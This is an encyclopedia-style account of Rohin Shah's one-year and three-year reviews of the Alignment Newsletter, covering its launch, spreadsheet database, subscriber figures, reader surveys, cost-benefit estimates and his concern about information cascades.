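# Rohin Shah's one-year and three-year reviews of the Alignment Newsletter

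## What the newsletter was and why Shah reviewed it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. A system aligned in this sense can still make mistakes, such as misjudging when it may interrupt someone, but those mistakes will not come from pursuing some other goal.

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of research on this problem. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, sending it by email and posting it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish and argue. He was then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and by his own account still new to the field. He later became a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and continued to write most of the content, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter*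 (2018), which he kept updating, lists 173 issues.

Shah published two reviews of the newsletter. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (the 2019 review) appeared on 10 April 2019, and a three-year retrospective (the 2021 review) appeared on 7 April 2021. Most of the following account of the newsletter's beginnings relies on Shah's memory, as recorded in an appendix to the 2019 review. Shah wrote the appendix for people who might want to start their own newsletter.

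### From a seminar to a public digest

At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that the members take turns finding new papers and sending them to one another. Shah already had a system for finding papers and was summarizing them for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it all himself. He would also include a quick summary of each paper and a note on who should read it, which would save his colleagues more time than a list of links.

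The digest soon proved useful, and Shah started to think about readers outside CHAI. For a little under two months he wrote it for the centre alone and kept changing it. CHAI later called this period an incubation in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The first public issue, dated 9 April 2018, went only to Shah and one test recipient. Other readers joined with the second issue, after he had announced the newsletter.

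One entry from that first issue shows the format. It covers two posts by Jameson Quinn on voting theory, the study of methods for turning many people's preferences into one choice. Shah described the posts in three sentences, explaining what voting theory studies and noting that the field is full of impossibility results but that some voting methods still do reasonably well in practice. He then added a paragraph labelled "My opinion", which connected the posts to alignment, as his summary had not. He wrote that an AI system that serves many people will have to combine their preferences somehow, and that anyone working on reward learning (getting a system to infer what people want) will run into the difficulties Quinn described. He doubted that the solutions would carry over, because voting theorists had designed them for cases like presidential elections.

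Shah put this entry among the three highlights at the top of the issue. The title appears again lower down, under the category "Handling groups of agents", with a pointer back to the highlights. Other categories in the issue include interpretability (working out what a trained system is doing inside), adversarial examples, and AI strategy and policy. Many articles in these categories have no summary, only a title and the authors' names.

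Another highlight, Matthew Rahtz's account of trying to reproduce a deep reinforcement learning paper, shows the original purpose more plainly. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error. Shah admitted that he couldn't easily summarize the account, and his opinion was mostly advice about who should read it. He thought people who regularly did such research would probably get little out of it, but everyone else should read it to learn what the work is like.

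In 2021 Shah wrote down the rules he had come to follow. A summary contains what the article's authors would agree with, and an opinion contains what the summarizer believes, whether or not the authors do. A highlight is an article that most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. Shah usually left claims he thought were wrong out of the summary, so someone who read only the summary couldn't tell what was missing. If such a claim was central to the article, he kept it in the summary and typically disputed it in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both the summary and the opinion before publication, and they were usually happy apart from specific nitpicks.

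Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. In the 2019 review, he argued that papers lean towards the positive because authors write up ideas they think are important, and many write partly to impress. A researcher who did not do the work can therefore help less involved readers judge how much a result matters. Nobody supplied this outside view on the articles Shah wrote himself, and he said he saw no easy fix. He also kept his strong criticisms out of the public version, which must have limited how much his opinions could correct the positive lean.

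The summaries changed more than anything else over the first year. At launch, Shah wanted them to tell researchers enough to decide whether to read a paper. Later, he wanted some to be good enough that researchers didn't need to read the paper, and he often aimed to make a paper's summary more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion combined. He did not know exactly why his aim had changed.

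### The database behind the emails

Before the first public issue, Shah moved his reading notes from a Google Doc into a spreadsheet and wrote a script that generated the email from it. He or a contributor filled in each article's summary and opinion. The public copy of the spreadsheet contained everything the newsletter had sent, along with a few other papers.

That is why he asked readers to stop thinking of him as the person who summarizes papers every week. He described himself instead as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet and "incidentally also sends out a changelog" of it. A changelog is a list of the changes in a new version of a piece of software. The joke is a fair description of how he worked. He was also suggesting that the weekly email was one way to use the database, and perhaps not the best one for some people.

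Shah suggested a few other uses for the database. Someone starting a literature review could go to the relevant category and use the summaries to pick which papers to read in full. Someone who had just come across an interesting paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion first. Searching would also help with ideas that had only appeared in blog posts, for which Google Scholar is less useful. Shah used the database in these ways a couple of times a week, often to check what he had once thought of a paper. But he pointed out that he was an unusual user. The categories made intuitive sense to him because he had created them, and he read far more than most researchers, so his own habit is weak evidence that other people would find the database as useful.

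It also had gaps. In 2019 it contained nothing from before 2018, and it covered little work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent. Shah found good work in that area hard to understand and often skipped it. He thought the coverage was pretty good for the subfields he knew best.

Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, which Shah hoped would bring in AI researchers in China. Robert Miles recorded the newsletter as a podcast. In 2021 Ozzie Gooen released AI Safety Papers, an app for searching a bibliography of AI safety work. The app also included the newsletter's summaries, and Shah told readers they might prefer it to the spreadsheet for looking up past issues, although it did not update automatically.

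Shah had two small requests for Gooen. One was to relabel the "Shah blurb" column, since other people had written some of the summaries. He also wanted each summary to link to the issue it came from, because readers would otherwise miss the opinion, and because some summaries referred to "the previous summary", which makes no sense to someone reading a single entry.

### Launch decisions

In the appendix to the 2019 review, Shah defended several choices he had made before or around the launch. Two of them rest on the idea that people's willingness to try new things is a limited, shared resource, and that each launch uses some of it. If a few alignment newsletters had already fizzled out, he argued, people would have expected the next one to fail and would not have subscribed.

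So Shah tested the newsletter privately for several weeks inside CHAI, because he wanted to be fairly confident that it was good before he asked strangers to try it. By the fourth internal issue he had found that he could not summarize everything he linked to, so he began including some links without summaries. He also sorted the articles into more categories, and both changes are visible in the first public issue. He wasn't sure how much this approach differed from the usual startup advice to test early and iterate quickly. Where it did differ, he was arguing for more planning, because a startup under fierce competition has no reason to worry about using up a shared resource.

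The testing was limited because the testers were Shah's colleagues. They could tell him whether researchers at one centre liked the format, but they did not lead him to the longer summaries, which he developed only after the launch. His one stated regret was that he had not first studied other newsletters in more detail, such as Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research. He thought he might then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries at the start, instead of taking a couple of months to move in that direction.

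The shared resource is also why Shah promised himself that he would write the newsletter for at least six months, even if he lost faith in it, as long as most other people still thought it valuable. If it had ended because nobody wanted an alignment newsletter, people would at least have learned that, but if Shah had quit out of boredom, they would have learned nothing and the next person would have found it harder to try.

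By April 2019 he had replaced this with a rolling three-month commitment. He could decide to stop at any time, but he would then keep writing for three more months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter. He never promised an issue every week. He had recently fallen more than a week behind and did not consider this a mistake, because he wanted to be free to put more urgent work first.

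Shah could not point to any good outcome from the promise, but still thought he had been right to make it. That is reasonable, since such a promise only matters if the person who made it wants to quit, and nothing in his account suggests that he wanted to in those first six months.

Shah had better evidence for flexible automation, because he could name specific times it had helped. When Richard Ngo began contributing in September 2018, Shah only had to add a "Summarizer" column to the spreadsheet and change a few lines of code. The script threw an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it didn't recognize the summarizer's name (a blank meant Shah). It could also use the same data to produce a public issue and a private one for CHAI that kept the strong criticisms. Later he added a tag that found an earlier entry and linked to it, which saved a lot of tedious copying, and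 he was a bit embarrassed at how long he had taken to think of it. A ready-made mailing tool might have sent the emails just as well, but he doubted it would have been as easy to adapt to needs he hadn't foreseen.

Shah warned against taking this record at face value. He wrote that he knew of few mistakes mainly because he got so little feedback. He was also sure that, in listing his good decisions, he was "rationalizing some of these with hindsight" and had forgotten other considerations that turned out not to matter. The appendix is most useful as a set of reasons that someone planning a similar project could weigh. It can't show that the newsletter succeeded because of them, since there was no second newsletter, launched without testing or promises, to compare it with.

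### Two different reviews

Shah said he reviewed the newsletter in 2019 to assess its impact and work out what, if anything, to change. By then it was what he was best known for and took up a good part of his week, but he had little idea what readers got from it because they rarely commented. He wrote that he might conceivably stop or scale back significantly.

The one-year review is a 21-minute read by the EA Forum's count. Shah went through the subscriber figures, weighed the benefits he could think of against the time it took and the harm it might do, and considered how the newsletter might cover a growing literature. CHAI announced the review in *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), writing that he had "estimated how valuable it has been". Shah wrote more modestly that in that part of the review he would "try and fail to figure out whether the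 benefits outweigh the costs".

Shah also used the 2019 review to ask readers for feedback. He asked them to fill in a three-minute survey and listed nine questions he wanted views on, starting with how valuable the newsletter was to them. He preferred that anyone who planned to read the review anyway do so before taking the survey. That probably made the answers better informed, but it also meant that some respondents had just read his own list of likely benefits.

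The 2021 review is about a quarter as long. Shah called it much less interesting than the earlier one because not much had changed, and he skipped the opening summary for the same reason. He updated the figures and described changes to the content and the team, including changes in how he chose articles, which a reader might consider significant. He noted that a new design, introduced in March 2020, had resolved his old complaint that each issue was a "giant wall of text". He advised busy readers to read only the highlights, or to ignore the weekly email, keep the database open and search it whenever a paper looks interesting.

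Shah wrote almost nothing about the newsletter's impact. He was as uncertain about it as he had been two years earlier and still endorsed what he had written then. Any new information about the newsletter's value would have to come from readers, so he asked them to take another survey, this time with two minutes of mandatory questions.

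## Who read the newsletter and what they said about it

### The mailing list

Shah's most reliable information about his readers came from Mailchimp, the service that sent the emails. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* reports 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019. Two years later there were 2,443, and the EA Forum's entry on the newsletter gives a figure of over 2,600 for May 2022. These counts exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, or listened to the podcast.

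As the list grew, a smaller share of it opened each issue, and a much smaller share followed a link. The absolute numbers look less gloomy:

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| Subscribers clicking, per issue | 89–133 | about 98 |

Shah noted that about twice as many people opened a typical issue in 2021 as in 2019. He did not make the same calculation for clicks, which stayed at around 100 while the list gained more than 1,500 people.

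Shah was not too worried about the falling rates. One of his several explanations was that people lose interest over time and stop opening the emails without unsubscribing. In 2019 he had thought this effect was negligible and preferred the explanation that the keenest people sign up first and later subscribers bring the average down. The figures are consistent with either explanation. If the original 889 subscribers kept opening half their emails, later subscribers must have opened about 32% of theirs to produce the 2021 total. If later subscribers opened half of theirs, the original group's rate must have dropped to about 20%. Data on individual subscribers could have distinguished the two explanations, but Shah wrote in 2019 that he didn't care enough to look.

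He also guessed that a lack of publicity had lowered the open rate, because new subscribers are more likely to open emails. But the list grew by about 65 people a month in the two years after the 2019 review, compared with about 40 a month in the five months before it, when Shah thought growth was mostly by word of mouth. It's more plausible that the open rate fell because more subscribers had been on the list for a long time, which would have happened with or without publicity. Almost nobody had been on it for more than a year in April 2019, but many people had by 2021.

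None of this accounts for the whole fall in clicks, because the share of people opening an issue who clicked on something also fell, from between 20% and 30% in 2019 to only about 10% by 2021. Shah attributed this to summarizing fewer articles and to writing summaries that taught readers more, so that they had less need of the originals. That is plausible, and it would make the click-through rate a poor measure of the newsletter, since a summary good enough to replace the article would lower the rate. But Shah also suspected that some subscribers opened the email and closed it straight away, which would lower the rate too.

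At the beginning of the pandemic, the newsletter's open rate alternated between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah had no idea why. Readers' interest probably didn't swing that much from issue to issue, so Mailchimp's figures may partly reflect something other than readers' behavior.

The early growth is easier to explain because it came in bursts. In most weeks of the first year, at most 25 people joined. More than 25 joined in each of the other seven weeks, which together account for 520 of the 889 subscribers. The launch announcement took the list from 2 people to 141, and Shah thought it probably also caused a jump of 90 two weeks later. He could no longer say what had caused a later jump of 77. Shortly after that came the biggest jump since the launch, when 112 people joined following a tweet on 23 July 2018 in which Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, named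 his favourite newsletters. Another 66 joined over the next two weeks, which Shah attributed to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, LessWrong's decision to feature issue 13, and the after-effects of the earlier attention. In the autumn, 36 more joined after Rosie Campbell wrote a blog post about her favourite newsletters.

Apart from the announcement, Shah had done nothing to attract these people, and he wasn't sure he wanted more of them. He wrote the newsletter assuming that readers knew the basic arguments about AI safety, and he doubted that someone who found it through a tweet would. A few readers had told him it was reasonably easy to follow, so he acknowledged that he might be worrying too much.

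### Who the subscribers were

Shah wrote for technical safety researchers, but he estimated that even if most of them and most people working on AI strategy and policy had signed up, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He guessed that the rest included people with an intellectual interest in AI safety who did not work on it full time, technical researchers interested in nearer-term topics such as fairness and bias, and non-technical researchers who wanted to know what AI could do.

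Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. He classed six as researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), four as members of the existential-risk community, three as students, three as people interested in AI and existential risk, two as AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, and two as people involved with AI startups. He could not easily find the other five.

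A sample of 25 is too small to estimate the field's share of subscribers precisely. If the four community members and the two sympathetic AI researchers count as the field, they make up 24% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 43%, or roughly 100 to 390 of the 889 subscribers. That range is consistent with Shah's ceiling of 200, but also with a number nearly twice as large. The sample does agree with his impression that people in the field were a minority of subscribers, though even this depends partly on who the missing five were.

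A larger sample would have narrowed the range, but it wouldn't have shown why people subscribed, which was what Shah most wanted to know. He was struck by how hard this was to work out for anyone he didn't already know. A public profile may show what someone does for a living, but he would have had to ask subscribers why they read the newsletter.

A commenter on the 2019 review tried to explain the number of subscribers by estimating how many people in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, were considering a career in AI risk. The movement's annual survey gets about 2,500 responses. Assuming that between 10% and 70% of members respond, the commenter put the membership at very roughly 10,000. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority, which the commenter rounded up to 2,000 people across the movement. Perhaps half of those were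 considering a career in the field, which gives 1,000 people, close to the size of Shah's list.

The match is weak evidence because carrying the 10% and 70% through the same steps gives a range of about 290 to 2,000 people, even without allowing for doubt about whether respondents are typical or half is the right fraction. A match in size also doesn't show that the list contains the right people, and Shah's sample included six researchers who had shown no public interest in existential risk. Shah thought the figure was roughly plausible but far above what he had seen. He would have guessed that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field, though he accepted that there could be a large group he never met, or that he and the commenter meant different things by a career in the field.

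Shah was surprised that so many outsiders found the newsletter valuable, since he relied on jargon and intuitions that he didn't explain. The only explanation he considered plausible was that the newsletter was easier to understand than he thought, or at least that people could get the gist without following everything. He also listed three he didn't find plausible: people used it only to find papers, the summaries gave them an illusion of understanding, or they enjoyed feeling part of an elite group who could follow the jargon.

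Some replies suggest that he was right about people getting the gist. One reader, not yet seriously involved in AI research, did not follow most of it in detail but wanted to keep some sense of the field in case they became more involved a few years later. Another, a self-described relative layperson, valued the occasional entry that used an analogy or model they already knew. A second-year college student looked up whatever they didn't understand and was gradually building knowledge that way. The student laughed at the elite-group theory and admitted it might be true of them for now.

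Other readers were more committed. One did not know how they would find all the relevant new papers and posts if the newsletter disappeared. Another found it extremely helpful for keeping up with alignment research and singled out the section on other progress in AI. When someone suggested that casual readers used LessWrong while serious ones subscribed by email, Shah replied that plenty of email subscribers also skimmed. He expected far more skimmers than thorough readers, so comments from a few skimmers gave him little evidence about whether thorough readers existed.

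### The reader surveys

Shah does not appear to have published the results of the survey he ran with the 2019 review. At least one answer is public, because the respondent copied it into the comments. This reader was a layman who helped with infrastructure for technical people and looked at the newsletter sporadically to keep up with overall trends. They asked for a higher-level yearly or quarterly digest, partly to see whether Shah still thought the same papers were important. Shah liked the idea and considered writing one every 25 issues.

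Shah published results from the 2021 survey, which received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate that he left in. That is 2.7% of the subscribers, or about 7% of the number who opened a typical issue. Based on the names people gave, he thought alignment researchers and others in the field had responded at a noticeably higher rate than ordinary readers. The survey therefore mostly reached the readers he was writing for and provides little information about the outsiders who had puzzled him in 2019. It presumably also missed people who had tried the newsletter and stopped reading it.

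Respondents rated the newsletter and its parts on a five-point scale: "Useless", "Meh", "Fairly useful", "Keep doing this" and "This is amazing!" Shah converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them.

| What respondents rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Long summaries (a full issue on one topic) | 3.88 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
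| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |

These are high marks, but three of the five options are favourable, which makes a high average easier to get. Shah noticed that the newsletter as a whole scored higher than any of its parts. He reasoned that people subscribe if they like one or two components, so everyone rates the whole highly but only some rate any given component highly.

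The low score for long summaries surprised Shah, because readers had praised them unprompted. He decided to write fewer, keeping them for topics like a major forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and writing less about topics like infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents should reason under uncertainty. One reader replied that they would be sad to see the long summaries go. The survey only weakly supports his decision. The four lowest averages are within 0.14 of one another. If individual ratings varied by about a point, which is common on such a scale, each average from 66 people has a standard error of about 0.12, so those four could easily have ranked differently in another sample. The gap of 0.39 between long and regular summaries is more likely to be real.

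Readers also rated regular summaries 0.32 higher than opinions. In 2019 Shah had thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. The ratings don't support this view, but they don't rule it out, since a minority of readers might get a great deal from the opinions.

In the free-text answers, by far the most common comment was that the newsletter helped people keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This was what Shah had hoped researchers would get from it. One or two people asked for links to interesting papers that he had no time to summarize. He had included such links in the early issues but stopped because nobody seemed to click on them, and he had no plans to start again. If he was right that few people clicked on them, dropping them can't explain much of the fall in the click-through rate.

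Shah also asked whether the survey had been worth doing. He assumed that each response took five minutes, for a total of 5.5 hours of other people's time. He thought that what he had learned was probably worth between 5 and 10 hours, so he considered it close.

### The 2022 survey of alignment resources

Both of Shah's surveys went to readers of the newsletter, so neither could show how many people in the field did not read it. A survey by Daniel Filan, host of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, comes closer to measuring this. *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (2022) covers 24 resources, including books, courses, podcasts and newsletters. In June and July 2022, Filan asked people to select the ones they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rate how useful each was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

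For each group of respondents, Filan listed the resources with the highest average usefulness and those with the highest "total usefulness", which is the average rating multiplied by the number of people who gave one. Dividing the total by the average gives the number of people who had used a resource. Where the newsletter is missing from a list, its score was no higher than the lowest score on that list.

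| Group (these overlap) | Size | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Implied newsletter readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 139 | 117 | 2.5 or less | at least 46 |
| Trying to move into a technical alignment career | 68 | 76 | 2.7 or less | at least 28 |
| Spending some time on technical alignment problems | 51 | 42 | 2.6 | 16 |
| Paid to do technical alignment research | 30 | 19 or less | 3.2 | at most 6 |

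A commenter on Filan's post did this division for the last two groups. The commenter wrote that the newsletter had scored well and probably took less time than some of the resources above it, but that its main purpose was to help people who work on alignment keep up with the field. Only 16 of 51 people working on alignment problems, and at most 6 of 30 paid researchers, had used it. The commenter thought this was pretty low and counted it as evidence against that purpose.

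The arithmetic is right, but the denominators are probably too large. Because of an error in the survey, Filan lost the ratings of anyone who went back and changed an answer. Only 99 entries had usable ratings, while 139 had information about the respondent. The group sizes must come from the larger set, because one group, people interested in alignment research, has 109 members. If the losses fell evenly across the groups, about 21 paid researchers and 36 people working on alignment problems gave usable ratings. The newsletter's share would then rise to at most 29% of the paid researchers and about 44% of the wider group. The commenter's method also implies that only nine of the 30 paid researchers had spent half an hour talking to alignment researchers at conferences, which is hard to believe and suggests the same problem.

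The way Filan found respondents has the opposite effect. Shah advertised a survey on alignment resources in issue 172 of the Alignment Newsletter, whose audio version came out on the *Alignment Newsletter* podcast on 5 July 2022. He said the survey was by an outside collaborator in partnership with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organization that supports the effective altruism movement. An anonymous LessWrong post of 30 June, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), asked for responses in much the same terms. Filan later wrote that CEA had helped shape and promote his survey, and that he had asked many people to publicize it so that respondents would not guess it was his and go easy on his podcast. No one seems to have said outright that these were the same survey, but they almost certainly were, because the subject, dates, CEA's involvement and hidden author all match.

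If so, newsletter readers were more likely than other people to hear about the survey, and the true share of researchers who used the newsletter was probably lower than in Filan's sample. Anyone who had read a few issues at any time since 2018 would also have passed the low threshold of 30 minutes. So the commenter's worry still applies with the corrected denominators, although the numbers are too small to judge how serious it is.

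It also seems to conflict with Shah's remark in the 2019 review that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. Each could have been accurate at the time, since three years had passed between them. Issue 172 opened with an apology for a hiatus of several months, so someone who had recently entered the field would have had few new issues to read.

The paid researchers who did use the newsletter gave it an average rating of 3.2, second only to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects. On average, they put the chance that they would recommend it to a fellow professional in the 60–80% band. For newcomers, they preferred other resources, such as an introductory course and Robert Miles's videos. But people trying to enter the field were also using the newsletter, and among them it came second in total usefulness, behind the podcast of the careers organization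 80,000 Hours. Filan cautioned that when a few people choose a resource and rate it highly, it is hard to tell whether those who didn't choose it would have found it useful too. This caution applies to the newsletter, since its 3.2 average came from at most six ratings.

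## Shah's estimate of costs, benefits and possible harm

Shah wrote the 2019 review, *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, before any of the published survey results existed, so he had to judge the newsletter from the benefits he could imagine, the hours he had spent and the thanks he had received. Of these, he put numbers only on the hours.

### Five possible benefits

| Possible benefit | Shah's view in April 2019 |
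|---|---|
| Technical researchers learn about subfields other than their own | His original aim, and probably most of the value, but he was very unsure of it |
| Newcomers build up knowledge without needing a mentor | He had expected this to be small and no longer knew |
| AI safety gains a better reputation, especially among other AI researchers | He had not expected this, because he had not expected so many readers |
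| Shah and CHAI gain a reputation that gives people good reason to listen to them | Also unexpected |
| Readers outside long-term safety and AI strategy get something from it | He knew little about this and counted it as zero |

Shah's case rested mostly on the first benefit. He thought researchers would keep up with the field less well without the summaries. But he also thought it entirely possible that the newsletter did not broaden anyone's reading, which would leave only the reputational benefits.

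Shah was fairly confident that the reputational benefits were real. He argued that a writer who discusses current AI well, alongside more speculative predictions, is clearly not a random outsider criticizing AI researchers. He had direct evidence of the benefit to his own reputation. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (August 2019), he told prospective writers that the newsletter had made him well known in some communities. He had no comparable evidence for the field's reputation, and named no AI researcher who had come to take safety more seriously after reading an issue.

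Shah counted the benefit to outsiders as zero, which left out most of the mailing list. This makes his estimate cautious, as long as the newsletter did those readers no harm. Outsiders are also hard to tell apart from newcomers. For example, the college student who looked up every unfamiliar term could turn out to be either.

### The hours

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had joined as writers the previous autumn, spent another 2 to 5 hours between them. Issues had become more detailed over the year, but Shah's time per issue had stayed about the same because Ngo and Hendrycks had taken over some of the summarizing.

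Shah would have read and summarized some of the papers anyway, so he separately counted the "extra hours" he spent only because the newsletter existed. At first he spent 4 or 5 extra hours a week, because he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit. By April 2019 he was less inclined to, and the extra hours had doubled to between 8 and 10, although his total was still 15 hours a week.

For the whole year he estimated 700 to 800 hours, of which 300 to 400 were extra. These figures are consistent. He had sent 52 issues, which at 15 hours each comes to 780 hours. If the extra hours rose steadily, they averaged between 6 and 7.5 a week, or 312 to 390 over the year. The estimate of extra hours could still be wrong, because it depends on how much Shah would have read without the newsletter, which he could only guess.

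He compared the 300 to 400 hours with the time he had spent on two research projects, one about inferring what people want from the state of the world around them and the other about learning people's biases. Together, the projects had taken him about as long, including the papers, blog posts and talks. He could therefore have done roughly two more projects like these in the time he spent on a year of newsletters.

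Shah did not work out how much readers would have to gain to justify the extra hours, so the following break-even calculation is not his. Spread over 52 issues, 350 extra hours is about 400 minutes an issue. If 100 to 200 researchers read every issue, each had to save about 2 to 4 minutes an issue for the field to break even. One summary would save that much if it spared a reader a search, or a paper they would have abandoned halfway through. If only 20 to 40 researchers read every issue, each had to save about 10 to 20 minutes. The smaller readership may be more realistic, since Filan's 2022 survey suggests that only a minority of paid researchers used the newsletter.

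These savings have to come on top of the time people spend reading the newsletter, so an issue that takes 15 minutes to read has to save each person in the larger group 17 to 19 minutes. The calculation leaves out the time of Ngo and Hendrycks, who probably put in 60 to 150 hours over about 30 issues. If all of that time counts as extra, the break-even figures rise by a sixth to two fifths. The calculation also treats an hour of Shah's time as worth the same as an hour of anyone else's.

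A more basic problem is that saved time was not the main benefit Shah hoped for. A researcher who would never have opened a paper on interpretability loses a few minutes by reading its summary, and may gain nothing for their own work or may find an idea for a new project. Shah could not measure this benefit in minutes and needed readers to tell him about it.

### The missing comments

Leaving aside one colleague at CHAI with whom he talked often, Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. He could see why email subscribers might not reply, but he also posted every issue on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter, where commenting is easy.

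Shah thought readers might have little to comment on because they used the newsletter as a list of interesting links, though he was fairly confident that many also valued the summaries and opinions. He also thought that what he wrote might be reasonable, because somebody would surely have corrected him if it wasn't. But if he was only telling people what they already believed, he wasn't sure he was accomplishing anything.

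Shah thought the most likely explanation was that he told readers things they hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they read them. Even this worried him, because he shared an intuition from Raemon's *Writing That Provokes Comments* (2017). Raemon often upvoted a good essay and moved on, but did not trust that people who do this are really learning anything, since much of the learning happens when they discuss an idea and work out how to apply it.

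Raemon offered no test of this intuition, and the same post contains reasons not to read much into silence. Raemon had noticed that people comment when a writer is wrong or controversial, or when they feel qualified to have an opinion. A digest of technical papers that avoids strong criticism gives readers few such reasons to comment. One commenter on the post, who had written about the card game Magic, expected about one comment per 1,000 page views by default. About 450 people opened each issue of Shah's newsletter, so a comment every three or four issues is one per 1,350 to 1,800 opens. The true rate was lower, because this count excludes people who read the newsletter on a website. Still, by this rule of thumb, the lack of comments that Shah found striking was only somewhat worse than normal.

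One reader, who had commented a few times, thought few people would see a comment on the newsletter, since many read it by email and those on the forums might not care about the particular paper. The reader suggested giving each important paper its own post on the Alignment Forum, with Shah's summary and opinion. Shah expected very few other people to comment on such posts, but thought the idea was worth trying.

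The researchers Shah most wanted to hear from may not have been in the habit of commenting. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a LessWrong thread from May 2019, opened with the observation that the vast majority of the many alignment researchers at a retreat posted and commented on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum either not at all or much less than the thread's author would have liked. The author hadn't had a chance to ask them why, but guessed that the reasons were harsh criticism, downvotes and the effort of writing compared with talking. Shah replied that he was put off mainly by the lack of people there who shared his outlook. He had recently moved one discussion from the comments to private messages, and estimated that he and the other researcher reached a shared understanding about five times faster that way.

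So the silence from readers is weak evidence for any of Shah's interpretations. Several people advised him to ask for feedback in the newsletter itself, as Import AI did, and at least one issue in 2021 ended by inviting readers to reply to the email.

### The risk of an information cascade

Shah could imagine many ways for the newsletter to do harm, but he thought only one, an information cascade, was important enough to consider. He believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there. They might then become far too confident in it by treating one another's agreement as evidence, even though it all came from the newsletter.

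*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out economists' simple model of how cascades start. People decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is more likely right than wrong, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their hints. If the first two people adopt it, the third should too, even if their own hint points the other way, because two adoptions outweigh one hint. The third decision then carries no information about the third person's hint, so everyone afterwards is in the same position and adopts too. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the crowd ends up with the right answer only about 75% of the time, however large it grows. If people could see all the earlier hints, a large crowd would almost certainly get it right.

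The model gives some support to Shah's worry. If people think the first person's hint is even slightly better than their own, the second person already does best to copy the first, and everyone ends up relying on a single hint. A respected writer who comments on papers before most people have read them is in a similar position to the first person, and the reputation Shah counted as a benefit would strengthen the effect. But he published reasons as well as verdicts, which is closer to letting people see the hints. That helps less if readers skip the paper, because they see only the evidence he selected.

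Shah's version also requires people to mistake one another's agreement for fresh evidence. He feared that researchers would do this, which would make a wrong belief harder to dislodge. People in the model instead know that copied decisions add no information, so their confidence stops growing, and a small amount of new public evidence can change their minds.

Overall, Shah was not too worried. The newsletter covered so much that he seriously doubted a single idea could spread widely through it, since some people would always forget that idea. The possible exceptions were "big" ideas that he repeated often. The most obvious was his general opposition to the AI safety approach of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, but their approach still seemed quite common among researchers. He would also have been really surprised if existing researchers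 adopted a whole paradigm solely because their colleagues had, though he thought they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

This is fairly convincing about big ideas but less so about small ones. A mistaken opinion of one paper can do damage even if it reaches only the few people who might have built on that paper. Shah was also badly placed to notice a successful cascade, because to him it would have looked like people agreeing with something true.

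One reader thought the risk was even lower, because the newsletter very clearly separated Shah's opinions from those of a paper's authors, which should discourage uncritical agreement. The reader also expected people in this field to be unusually alert to cascades. The reader added that it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, because either the field was failing to settle questions or Shah was leaving out the ideas it might settle on.

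Shah replied that he would like his opinions to spread when they were right, but the question was what happened when they were wrong. Clear labelling did not reassure him much, because journalism has it too and people still agree uncritically with what journalists write. He admitted that those people are mostly not experts, but he worried about researchers reading about areas other than their own, so he thought the comparison "kinda sorta holds". This is a good reply, since the newsletter was meant to help those readers and they are the least able to check its claims. He accepted that the field's alertness to cascades weakened the comparison, and called this his main reason for not worrying more, though he wasn't confident that it was enough.

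To remedy this, the reader proposed having more people write opinions, ideally with two contributors disagreeing about the same paper. In August 2019 Shah wrote that he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and become worse at seeing an article from its author's perspective, and that he expected more writers to bring more diverse opinions. This was partly why he, too, had come to want more writers.

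Another reader suggested that the newsletter might also do harm by drawing attention to something dangerous or confidential. Shah answered that it covered only public documents. He agreed that it drew much more attention to them among safety researchers, but thought dangerous information was most worrying when it spread beyond that group, where the newsletter had much less influence.

### Why Shah avoided strong criticism

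Shah had decided at the start not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research, partly to guard against cascades. If the newsletter shaped what many people thought, he wanted to present views he disagreed with and summarize them as well as he could, instead of attacking what would inevitably be a strawman. He also didn't want to alienate people.

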